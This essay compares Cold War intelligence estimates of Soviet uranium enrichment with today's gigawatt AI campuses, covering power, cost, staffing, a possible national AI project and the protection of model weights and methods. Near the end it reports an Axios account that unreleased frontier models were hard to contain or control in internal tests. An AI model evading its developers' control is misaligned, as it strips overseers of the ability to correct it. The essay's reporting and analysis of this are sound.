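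A CIA officer also obtained a fur hat from someone who had recently lived in Tomsk. The hat's surface held 50 parts per billion of uranium, very slightly enriched in uranium-235. The laboratory found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors and explosions, so the uranium had not come from fallout or used fuel. Lowenhaupt concluded that there was an enrichment plant near Tomsk and directed the flight to the tailor's fenced area.

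On August 21 the U-2 photographed a complex of about 40 square miles there, with reactors, a plutonium separation plant under construction and a diffusion plant. The diffusion plant had four working buildings and a fifth under construction. It was about one-sixth the size of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, which by then drew about 2,000 megawatts, more than seven times Oak Ridge's wartime peak.

Lowenhaupt had expected such photographs to improve production estimates quickly, but specialists spent months studying them because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from the American ones. The photographs also did not show when each building had started operating. In 1958, a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site supplied many of those dates.

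### A reactor in a film

At a conference in Geneva in September 1958, Soviet scientists showed a film about a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia" and said each of its reactors would generate 100 megawatts of electricity at 22 percent efficiency. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* explains how the CIA worked out what the reactors were really for. Lowenhaupt had memorized the U-2 photographs of Tomsk before the conference, and he recognized the site.

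The Soviet delegation did not want to give up the film, so American engineers photographed the screen during showings. Frank McKeon, who had bought equipment for Hanford during the war, studied these pictures at the CIA. He used the control panels to count 2,100 fuel rod positions. A control rod gauge went up to 7.5 meters, which gave him the height of the core.

He still needed the reactor's width, and nothing in the film had a known size. But the U-2 photographs gave the building's dimensions, and analysts matched its windows inside and out to calculate that the reactor was 37 feet across. The fuel rods were therefore about 8.5 inches apart, close to the 8 inches analysts expected for a reactor that used graphite and natural uranium, like those at Hanford.

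Reeves identified the turbines from a picture in a 1957 Soviet journal. They used low-pressure steam, which meant an efficiency of 14 percent. The reactor therefore had to produce far more heat than the Soviet figure implied:

100 MW ÷ 0.22 ≈ 455 MW, but 100 MW ÷ 0.14 ≈ 714 MW.

This was the lower of two possible figures. The U-2 photographs showed a pipe through which the operators could discharge hot water instead of recirculating it. By discharging it, they could run the reactor at 1,700 megawatts of heat and still generate only 100 megawatts of electricity. At about one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt of heat, a full year's operation would yield roughly 260 kilograms at the lower power and 620 at the higher.

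Measuring the station's electricity output would not have helped to tell them apart. The higher figure was plausible, though. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, puts the output of similar reactors that the Soviet Union built later at about 500 kilograms each a year.

### From megawatts to kilograms

A diffusion plant's output is more directly related to its electricity use than a reactor's is, but an analyst must know the plant's efficiency to estimate one from the other. In 1954 American analysts called the lack of evidence on Soviet enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in their information. According to Bukharin, by 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but were still very uncertain about the plants' efficiency. To determine it, they would have needed details of the barriers, the compressors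 and how the operators ran them, which they could not learn from aerial photographs or power lines.

Russian figures published since then make it possible to see how much this mattered at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Suppose the plant drew 910 megawatts all year and was as efficient as a Western diffusion plant using 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work. Its annual output would have been

910,000 kW × 8,760 h ÷ 2,500 kWh ≈ 3.2 million units,

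enough for about 16,500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

Podvig estimates that the plant's actual capacity was 0.9 million units a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. If it grew steadily, it was about 1.2 million in mid-1959, enough for some 6,200 kilograms. An analyst who had the power right but assumed Western efficiency would have overestimated production by a factor of more than two and a half. The Soviet plant apparently used 6,000 to 7,000 kilowatt-hours per unit. That figure is approximate because Podvig reconstructed the capacity from partial records and some of the power may have gone to the town or to other equipment.

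American analysts seem to have allowed for some of this inefficiency. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, they estimated that the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by mid-1961. Podvig's capacity figures for all the plants, assuming steady growth between the known dates, suggest about 65,000. The analysts were less accurate in predicting growth, expecting a total of 285,000 kilograms by mid-1966, whereas the same calculation gives slightly under 200,000.

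### The centrifuges nobody noticed

In a gas centrifuge, the spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, so the gas near the center has more uranium-235. For a wall speed v and absolute temperature T, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 at the center exceeds the ratio at the wall by a factor of at most

exp(ΔM·v² ÷ 2RT),

where ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule, 0.003 kilograms per mole, and R is the gas constant. At 400 meters per second and room temperature this comes to about 1.10, a gain of 10 percent. One diffusion barrier gives at most 0.43 percent.

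A centrifuge plant therefore needs far fewer stages and does not have to recompress the gas after each one. The rotor also needs little power to keep spinning, because it turns in a vacuum on a thin needle, with a magnet holding the top.

General Groves dropped centrifuges during the war because they kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive. German and Soviet scientists working in the Soviet Union solved much of this problem. In 1952 Soviet specialists proposed a short rotor that stayed below the speed at which it would start to bend and vibrate. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, writes that Soviet industry was well suited to making large numbers of these fairly simple machines.

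A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges started up at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1957, two years before Reeves finished his estimate. The first industrial unit was installed in one of the existing diffusion buildings, so aerial photographs would not have shown a new plant. A much larger one followed in three phases, between 1962 and 1964 by Bukharin's account or between 1964 and 1966 by Podvig's. It had some 700,000 centrifuges and raised the site's capacity by about 40 percent.

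The electricity supply would not have revealed any of this. The table assumes 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work for diffusion and 50 for centrifuges.

| Output | Steady power with diffusion | Steady power with centrifuges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 units a year, the pilot plant | 430 kilowatts | 9 kilowatts |
| 720,000 units a year, the large plant | 205 megawatts | 4 megawatts |
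| 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year | 1.4 megawatts | 28 kilowatts |

The pilot plant's centrifuges needed about as much power as nine American homes. Those in the large plant needed less than half a percent of the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk. Reeves's margin of error was 150 megawatts. Early Soviet machines may have been less efficient, and a plant also needs power for lighting, cooling and pumps. But even if the large plant had used five times the power shown in the table, its use would have been much too small to stand out.

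In July 1964 American analysts wrote that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with centrifuges. According to Bukharin, they based this on the size of its diffusion plants. It was reasonable to think that a country with so much diffusion capacity had less need of another method. But those plants used so much electricity that the Soviet Union also had good reason to replace them, and the analysts had no measurement that could have detected the change.

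Soviet officials worked hard to keep the change secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges, patented the design in the West after his release. Soviet managers regarded this as plagiarism but decided not to protest, because that would have revealed that they were using the method. They gave up their own foreign patents for the same reason. Nikolai Sinev, the chief centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that the secret lasted more than 30 years. The Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s, before the secret came out.

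Americans were already worried that other countries might use centrifuges in secret. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a study from the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, compared countries' industrial capability with their chances of making a bomb using an open or hidden centrifuge plant. The Atomic Energy Commission sent the study to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, on July 16, 1964 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1965). The intelligence estimate that discounted Soviet centrifuges was dated the same day.

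After Verkh-Neyvinsk began replacing its diffusion equipment in 1967, its power supply became a misleading guide even to whether production was rising or falling. By Podvig's figures, the plant's diffusion capacity fell from 1.8 million units a year in 1962 to 1.3 million in 1971, while its total capacity rose to about 6.2 million. Analysts who estimated output from the power supply and assumed the plant still used only diffusion would have concluded that output had fallen by more than a quarter, when it could have more than tripled.

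According to Bukharin, the switch to centrifuges eventually cut electricity use across all four Soviet enrichment plants by a factor of ten, while capacity doubled or tripled. Each unit of separative work therefore took 20 to 30 times less electricity. By the time production for weapons ended in 1988, centrifuges had done about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment. Podvig estimates that the country had made about 1,250 tonnes (plus or minus 120) of weapons-grade uranium by then.

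A centrifuge plant can still release traces of enriched uranium like those on the hat from Tomsk. Such traces would have been little help at Verkh-Neyvinsk, because the site was already known to enrich uranium. They would be more useful for finding a secret plant, but *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* reports that nobody had deployed a robust system to do this, partly because of the cost and because simple countermeasures can defeat it.

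## A gigawatt AI campus beside Oak Ridge and Hanford

The Soviet Union could enrich uranium for weapons on a few megawatts by using centrifuges. Nobody has found a way to train a frontier AI model with so little power. The largest AI campuses, which are sites of one or more neighboring data center buildings filled with AI chips, now draw several times as much power as Oak Ridge did in 1945. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, needs about 1,200 megawatts and covers 875 acres. Between 300 and 1,000 people will run it once construction ends.

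### Abilene, building by building

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI data centers. President Trump announced it in January 2025, more than seven months after work started at Abilene. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, is building the Abilene campus. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 31, 2024. The eight buildings are nearly identical, so capacity and cost have grown by equal amounts with each one.

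| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | $3.9 billion |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | $7.8 billion |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | $15.6 billion |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | $23.4 billion |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | $31.2 billion |

The September figure is the best supported, because an Oracle executive told investors that day that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI assumed that the last two would take as long to finish as an earlier building had. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported in August that construction would end in 2027, so part of the campus may still be unfinished.

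IT power is the electricity that goes to the chips, servers and network equipment. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 1,200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That total is 46 percent more than the IT power, near the top of the usual 20 to 50 percent. Texas summers are hot, and the campus cools its chips with water in a closed loop, which saves water but uses more electricity than letting the water evaporate.

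Each building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Dividing 103 megawatts by 50,000 gives about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus has the computing power of about a million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. That is more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

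The campus draws on the Texas grid and also has its own 360-megawatt gas plant. Crusoe probably built the gas plant for speed, whereas K-25, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, had its own power station for technical reasons. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy data company Cleanview, finds from satellite images that the gas plant took only 13 months to build, and suggests that it let OpenAI start large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. Crusoe has said that it will use the turbines only for backup.

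The gas plant may grow much larger. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) counts 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators already on the site, and reports that the developers want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. By Cleanview's count, Crusoe has ordered enough turbines to generate about 1,180 megawatts, nearly enough to power the whole campus, though Crusoe did not say where it would install them.

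About 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports 7,000 that November. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, by Oracle executive Souders (2026), gives a peak of 9,000 and a total of nearly 20 million hours of work by June 2026. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, that is about 10,000 person-years, or an average of about 5,000 workers over the two years since land clearing began.

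The Army built a town for its workers at Oak Ridge, but many of the workers at Abilene rent on the local market. The average rent there reached almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, nearly 50 percent more than a year earlier. In June, a local university said that more than 100 of its incoming students had no housing for the fall. The cost of the campus does not include the higher rent that other tenants now pay.

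Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs at the Abilene campus, according to Hunt and colleagues, but Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) gives about 300. The lower figure is similar to Meta's plan for its El Paso campus, where the company expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction and just over 300 afterward, according to Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026). KWBU's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) reports that 53 tax agreements covering 34 data centers in Texas guaranteed 465 jobs in total, and that about half of the agreements required none. Actual employment is likely to be higher, since a guarantee is only a minimum.

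Sources also disagree about the campus's area. Epoch AI measured about 3.5 square kilometers on satellite images, which matches the 875 acres in a real estate report. Floodlight gives 1,100 acres, perhaps because it includes some neighboring land. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2,100 megawatts, and Microsoft took over the site next door. Nothing was running on that site in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

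### Other campuses, built and planned

At least one campus, the Amazon-owned site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more capacity running than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put it at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and $39.3 billion in October 2026.

New Carlisle uses 26 percent more power than Abilene but has about 20 percent less computing power, because it runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Per megawatt, Abilene has nearly 60 percent more computing power. Estimating New Carlisle's computing power from its electricity supply and the efficiency of Abilene's chips would be the same kind of mistake as assuming Western efficiency at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

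Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its IT power at 946 megawatts in early November. An undated version of Epoch AI's directory lists 1,246 megawatts, which would make Colossus 2 the largest AI campus in the world. The two figures probably come from different dates.

The largest plan is for an AI campus at Portsmouth, a former gaseous diffusion plant near Piketon, Ohio, where the United States enriched uranium. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, broke ground there in March 2026. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that OpenAI will rent about 8,000 megawatts of IT capacity, and that SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10,000 megawatts of new power generation for the campus. The first phase is for 800 megawatts. Data Center Frontier's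 *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* lists up to 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. OpenAI says the campus will use much less water than the diffusion plant did.

| Campus | User | IT power running in 2026 | IT power planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 1,925 megawatts by early 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 or 1,246 megawatts | – |
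| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 824 megawatts |
| Next to Stargate Abilene | Microsoft | None | 672 megawatts by late 2027 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | OpenAI | None | About 8,000 megawatts |

Announced capacity is a poor guide to what is running. In April 2026, the seven American Stargate sites that Epoch AI followed had more than 9,000 megawatts of planned capacity, including power for cooling, but only about 600 megawatts were running, all at Abilene. Construction can also fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1,000 megawatts of total power in July 2026, but in September, with six buildings running, it had reached about 900.

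### The three sites compared

The table compares Abilene with the two wartime sites. The dollar figures for Oak Ridge and Hanford are what the Manhattan Project spent on each through 1945, multiplied by 18 to adjust for consumer price inflation since then.

| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Stargate Abilene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 269 megawatts on average in August 1945 | At most about 85 megawatts in the reactor areas | 1,200 megawatts of capacity, probably 720 to 960 on average |
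| Share of national electricity | 0.9 percent | At most 0.3 percent | 0.14 to 0.19 percent |
| Land | 59,000 acres | 428,000 acres | 875 acres |
| Construction labor | More than 15,000 people at Y-12 alone in 1943 | A camp of 50,000 people | Up to 9,000 people |
| Operating staff | 9,000 people at K-25 alone | A staff town of 15,000 residents | 300 to 1,000 people expected |
| Cost in today's dollars | $21 billion | $7 billion | $31 billion |
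| Cost as a share of one year's GDP | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Time to build | 34 months from land purchase to the uranium for the first bomb | 20 months from site approval to the first reactor | 16 months to the first building, about 29 to the last |

In today's dollars the whole Manhattan Project cost about $34 billion, slightly more than Abilene and less than New Carlisle. But the American economy was much smaller then, with a GDP of about $228 billion in 1945. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the project's peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP, equal to about $122 billion a year today, which implies a current GDP of about $30.5 trillion. A campus would have to cost about $160 billion to match Oak Ridge's share of the economy.

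Abilene's capacity is about four and a half times Oak Ridge's average load in August 1945:

1,200 MW ÷ 269 MW ≈ 4.5.

It fits on about one sixty-seventh of the land:

59,000 acres ÷ 875 acres ≈ 67.

The power ratio slightly overstates Abilene's lead, because it compares the most Abilene can draw with what Oak Ridge actually drew. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. At that rate Abilene would average 720 to 960 megawatts, or 2.7 to 3.6 times as much as Oak Ridge. Enrichment also kept growing after the war, and by 1957 the Oak Ridge diffusion plant drew about 2,000 megawatts, more than any AI campus draws now.

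Abilene has about 300 times (4.5 × 67) as much power per acre as Oak Ridge had. Most of this difference comes from the land around the machines. The Army needed room for a town at Oak Ridge, and at both Oak Ridge and Hanford it kept the plants far apart in case of an accident. A data center can pollute its neighbors' air and add traffic to their roads, but it doesn't require moving residents off the surrounding land in case of an explosion.

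The buildings themselves differ much less. Planners allowed 80 megawatts for K-25, whose main building covered 44 acres, or about 1.8 megawatts an acre. Abilene's eight buildings cover about 89 acres and hold 824 megawatts of IT equipment, or about 9.3 megawatts an acre, about five times as much per acre as K-25. K-25's compressors and barriers took up a lot of room, while liquid cooling lets chips sit close together.

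### Why a campus needs so few people

The sites differ more in staff per megawatt than in building density. K-25 had about 110 people per megawatt, while Abilene would have fewer than one even with 1,000 people.

Automation accounts for much of this. People had to watch the Oak Ridge plants around the clock, whereas software at a data center assigns work to the chips and detects failures. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that the remaining jobs are in network operations, cybersecurity, maintenance and guarding the site. The people who design the models work elsewhere, so they aren't on the campus payroll.

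Construction also took less labor, partly because less of Abilene was built on site. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of IT power typically cost $44 billion, of which $30 billion went to computer hardware. If the same proportion holds at Abilene, about $21 billion of its $31 billion paid for computer hardware that arrived finished or nearly finished. The other $10 billion would have covered the buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, land and labor.

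The Army and its contractors also bought equipment from outside suppliers, but some of what they needed, such as K-25's barriers, did not exist when construction began. Oracle could order chips that Nvidia was already selling to other customers.

Counting suppliers would therefore change the comparison of labor far more than the comparison of cost. The price of the chips already includes the wages of the people who made them. No public count of the labor behind Abilene's hardware exists, but a rough assumption can show how much it might matter. Suppose every $500,000 of hardware takes one person-year of work somewhere in the supply chain. Then $21 billion of hardware would take

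$21,000,000,000 ÷ $500,000 = 42,000 person-years,

about four times the labor on the site. The real number could be much lower, because a large part of the price of a chip is Nvidia's profit. Together with the 10,000 person-years of construction, the total would be 52,000. Oak Ridge's workforce of May 1945, 82,000 people, put in that much work in about eight months. Counting the suppliers would narrow the gap in labor but not close it, and the Army's own suppliers would widen it again.

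Companies prefer broad job counts. Amazon told Skinner that its data center investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs in 2025, over twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Amazon's figure includes jobs at manufacturers, suppliers and local businesses that serve the workers, whereas the Army counted only its contractors' employees.

Counting suppliers' work would also lengthen the build time. The first building at Abilene went from cleared land to full operation in 16 months, but only because chip companies had spent years developing the chips and the factories that make them. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so counting them would put much of the campus's footprint outside Texas.

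### How fast AI's share of electricity is growing

American power plants generated about 31 gigawatts on average between 1943 and 1945 and generate about 500 gigawatts now, roughly 16 times as much. Abilene can therefore draw several times as much power as Oak Ridge did and still take a much smaller share of national electricity, which makes that share a poor way to compare a single campus with Oak Ridge.

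Abilene is also smaller relative to its regional grid than the atomic sites were. Its 1.2 gigawatts is 0.8 percent of Texas's generating capacity, which Berg and Ho put at 155 gigawatts. Oak Ridge's lines could deliver about 12 percent of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, and Verkh-Neyvinsk took about a seventh of the Urals' capacity.

Oak Ridge is better compared with all the AI data centers in the United States than with a single campus. Epoch AI estimates that these data centers drew about 5 gigawatts in late 2025, or 1 percent of the national total. Oak Ridge's share in August 1945 was almost exactly the same.

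The share has since grown, though nobody seems to have published a new national figure. Epoch AI projects that demand will reach 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. To get there from 5 gigawatts in two years, demand has to grow by a factor of 2 to 2.4 each year. By that estimate, it would have been 10 to 12 gigawatts in late 2026, or 2 to 2.4 percent of the national total.

As a rough check, Epoch AI tracked 96 sites in November 2026, with a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts including cooling. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would draw 12 to 16 gigawatts on average. If they were all in the United States, that would be 2.4 to 3.1 percent of the national total. Some are abroad, including two large ones in Malaysia, but the list also leaves out smaller American sites. Together, the two methods suggest a share of 2 to 3 percent, at least twice Oak Ridge's share.

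Computing power at the largest sites has grown even faster than their electricity use. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in November 2026. Oak Ridge's power use grew more slowly, rising about sevenfold in the 12 years after the war, an average of 18 percent a year.

AI data centers have also cost more than the bomb program, even relative to the economy. Abilene cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the 15.1 gigawatts at the tracked sites would have cost about $570 billion, or 1.9 percent of a year's American GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.8 percent through 1945. The AI figure is rough, since older sites have cheaper chips and some of the money went to other countries, but even half of it would be larger than the Manhattan Project's share.

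### How large a national AI project could be

This spending is split among competing companies. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what the United States could build by the end of 2027 if the government started a national project and pooled the companies' chips under one organization. They assumed the project would spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Apollo's peak was the higher of the two, at 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $244 billion a year today.

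They first worked out how much computing this money could buy. At the time, a dollar bought a chip capacity of about 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, and they expected that to improve by 30 percent a year. They assumed three years of spending at Apollo's level, 80 percent of it on hardware, followed by a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They also assumed that the chips would do 40 percent of their maximum work, and that using less precise numbers would double their speed. This gives

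0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>) × (2.44 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

They then projected that Nvidia's sales to American companies would total the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate lies between the two, at 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, which is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years earlier than the existing trend would.

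The second calculation does not depend on new government money, because Berg and Ho expected companies to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, nearly the equivalent of Apollo's share of GDP. A national project would mainly change who controlled the chips. They estimated that pooling the chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which alone would bring progress in scale forward by about a year.

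Power is the weaker part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 gigawatts, because chips would become more efficient. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment. The Manhattan Project had similar priority through its AAA rating. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did.

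Epoch AI's later figures point to a higher demand. Its April 2026 projection for the seven Stargate sites was just over 9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 20 million H100s. At that efficiency, 27 million would need about

27 ÷ 20 × 9 ≈ 12 gigawatts,

and at Abilene's efficiency they would need 32. Part of the difference may come from the assumption that the chips do 40 percent of their maximum work. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the power by the same factor, but a chip working at 40 percent of its top speed usually draws more than 40 percent of its top power. A demand of 12 gigawatts would exceed all the new gas capacity they counted for 2027, so the project would have to take power from existing plants or spread the training over several sites.

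Berg and Ho listed several reasons why a national project might fall short, and they neither predicted nor recommended one. A war over Taiwan could make the government want such a project while cutting off its supply of chips. A sudden rise in demand could push up prices. Developers also have to test their methods at smaller scales before a very large training run, and more chips do not necessarily speed up those tests.

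## Staff, secrets and theft at a frontier AI company

A national project of the kind Berg and Ho describe would pool millions of chips, but relatively few people would develop the models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. At Oak Ridge, K-25 alone had 9,000 people monitoring it.

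### How many of them do research

Neither total separates researchers from people in sales, support or management, so the share doing research is uncertain. The companies hire both. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a marketing chief, the head of Google Cloud's partner programs and a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs among OpenAI's prominent recruits that year.

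Scientists were a small minority in the atomic programs. The *Cleveland Press* put the population of Los Alamos at 5,000 to 6,000 in March 1944. Even 6,000 scientists would have equaled less than 5 percent of the 125,310 people contractors employed on the project that June. Other laboratories had scientists too, but many Los Alamos residents were technicians, soldiers or family members. In the Soviet program of 1951, the weapons laboratory and the plants together had only about a sixth of the workforce.

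The ratio of researchers to operating staff is very different at an AI company once construction ends. If only a third of OpenAI's 4,500 employees did research, those 1,500 people would outnumber the 300 to 1,000 expected to run the Abilene campus. That comparison excludes staff at the other data centers OpenAI uses. The builders at Abilene, who numbered 9,000 at their peak, would have outnumbered the whole company.

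Spending differs in the same way. The Manhattan Project spent 4 percent of its money on Los Alamos. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, so personnel made up 26 percent of the two combined. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's personnel costs include its sales staff and its compute also serves customers.

High pay explains much of that 26 percent. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that each employee cost the company an average of $106,920 a month in the third quarter, or about $1.3 million a year, including stock. The calculation appears to use end-of-quarter headcount, so the true average was somewhat higher if Anthropic was still growing.

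### Staff who move to rivals

Researchers can take what they know to a competitor. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a rival. Trade-secret law still protects documents and code, but a company would struggle to prove that a former employee had used a remembered idea.

Competition for researchers is intense. Kabir reports that one researcher left Meta in September 2026, a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a "steady exodus" of well-known people from OpenAI. These cases don't provide a turnover rate to compare with the 6.6 percent a month among Oak Ridge's plant operators. But a senior AI researcher who leaves may know why a training run succeeded, while operators who left Oak Ridge usually didn't know what the plant made.

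Fast hiring adds to the risk. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82 percent of its September 2026 staff had joined within the previous 21 months. The Army also hired quickly and failed to check George Koval's background properly.

### What the companies publish

AI companies used to publish much more about their methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and amount of compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Georgy Flerov inferred a secret weapons program from physicists' silence about fission. Silence about AI methods reveals much less, because everyone already knows that the companies are building models.

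Frontier AI companies publish far more about their business than the Army did. Manhattan Project security officers checked the statements that contractors filed when they sold stock, in case they revealed secrets. Anthropic had to file such a statement for its IPO. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the filing shows $637 billion of commitments to buy computing, including payments to SpaceX that could reach $3.1 billion a month. Soviet intelligence would have valued a comparable list of du Pont's contracts. But investors can learn from Anthropic's filing how much computing it is buying without learning how to train Claude.

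### Weights, methods and unreleased models

An AI company has three main kinds of technical secret, which differ in how easily they leak.

| Secret | Form | How it could leak | What the recipient gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | A very large file | Hacking, a disloyal employee, a stolen drive | A working model |
| Training methods | Code, documents and what employees remember | Stolen documents, staff who change jobs, careless talk | Help with building a model |
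| How capable unreleased models are | A test score, or a sentence | Staff who talk to reporters, outside testers | A better idea of how far ahead the company is |

Nobody can memorize the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion of them, stored at one byte each. The file is then a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds,

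a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a million bytes a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

The company cannot keep the weights in one place, though, because every group of chips that runs the model needs a copy. The chips often belong to someone else. Oracle owns those at Abilene, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and SpaceX. Protecting the weights therefore depends partly on other companies' buildings and staff.

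Weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and people were soon running the models on their own computers. The models were much weaker than today's, and Meta had already shared them outside the company.

Training methods are harder to guard because employees need to know them to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable knowledge, such as which approach failed at large scale, can be explained in a few sentences. Klaus Fuchs could explain just as briefly why plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told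 its staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

Restricting what each team knows about the others' work could limit such losses, but it could also slow research, as Leo Szilard complained it had in the Manhattan Project. An AI company that did this would risk slowing its research while competitors were trying to overtake it.

### What a visible campus doesn't reveal

The capability of an unreleased model is the easiest of these secrets to pass on, since one employee can reveal it in a conversation. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some staff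 were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report relies heavily on insiders, and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but neither company disputed in its response that it had such models. Outsiders learned about the models from insiders, whereas anyone could count the buildings at Abilene on satellite images.

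A rough calculation shows how little the buildings reveal. The finished campus has the computing power of about a million H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the campus could repeat it in

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 million seconds,

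or about two weeks. In a year of full use, it could train one model with some 25 times the compute of Grok 4, or 25 models of Grok 4's size, or none at all if the chips spent the year answering customers' questions. An observer who knew the campus's exact power use would still have to find out which of these had happened, and then how good the resulting model was.

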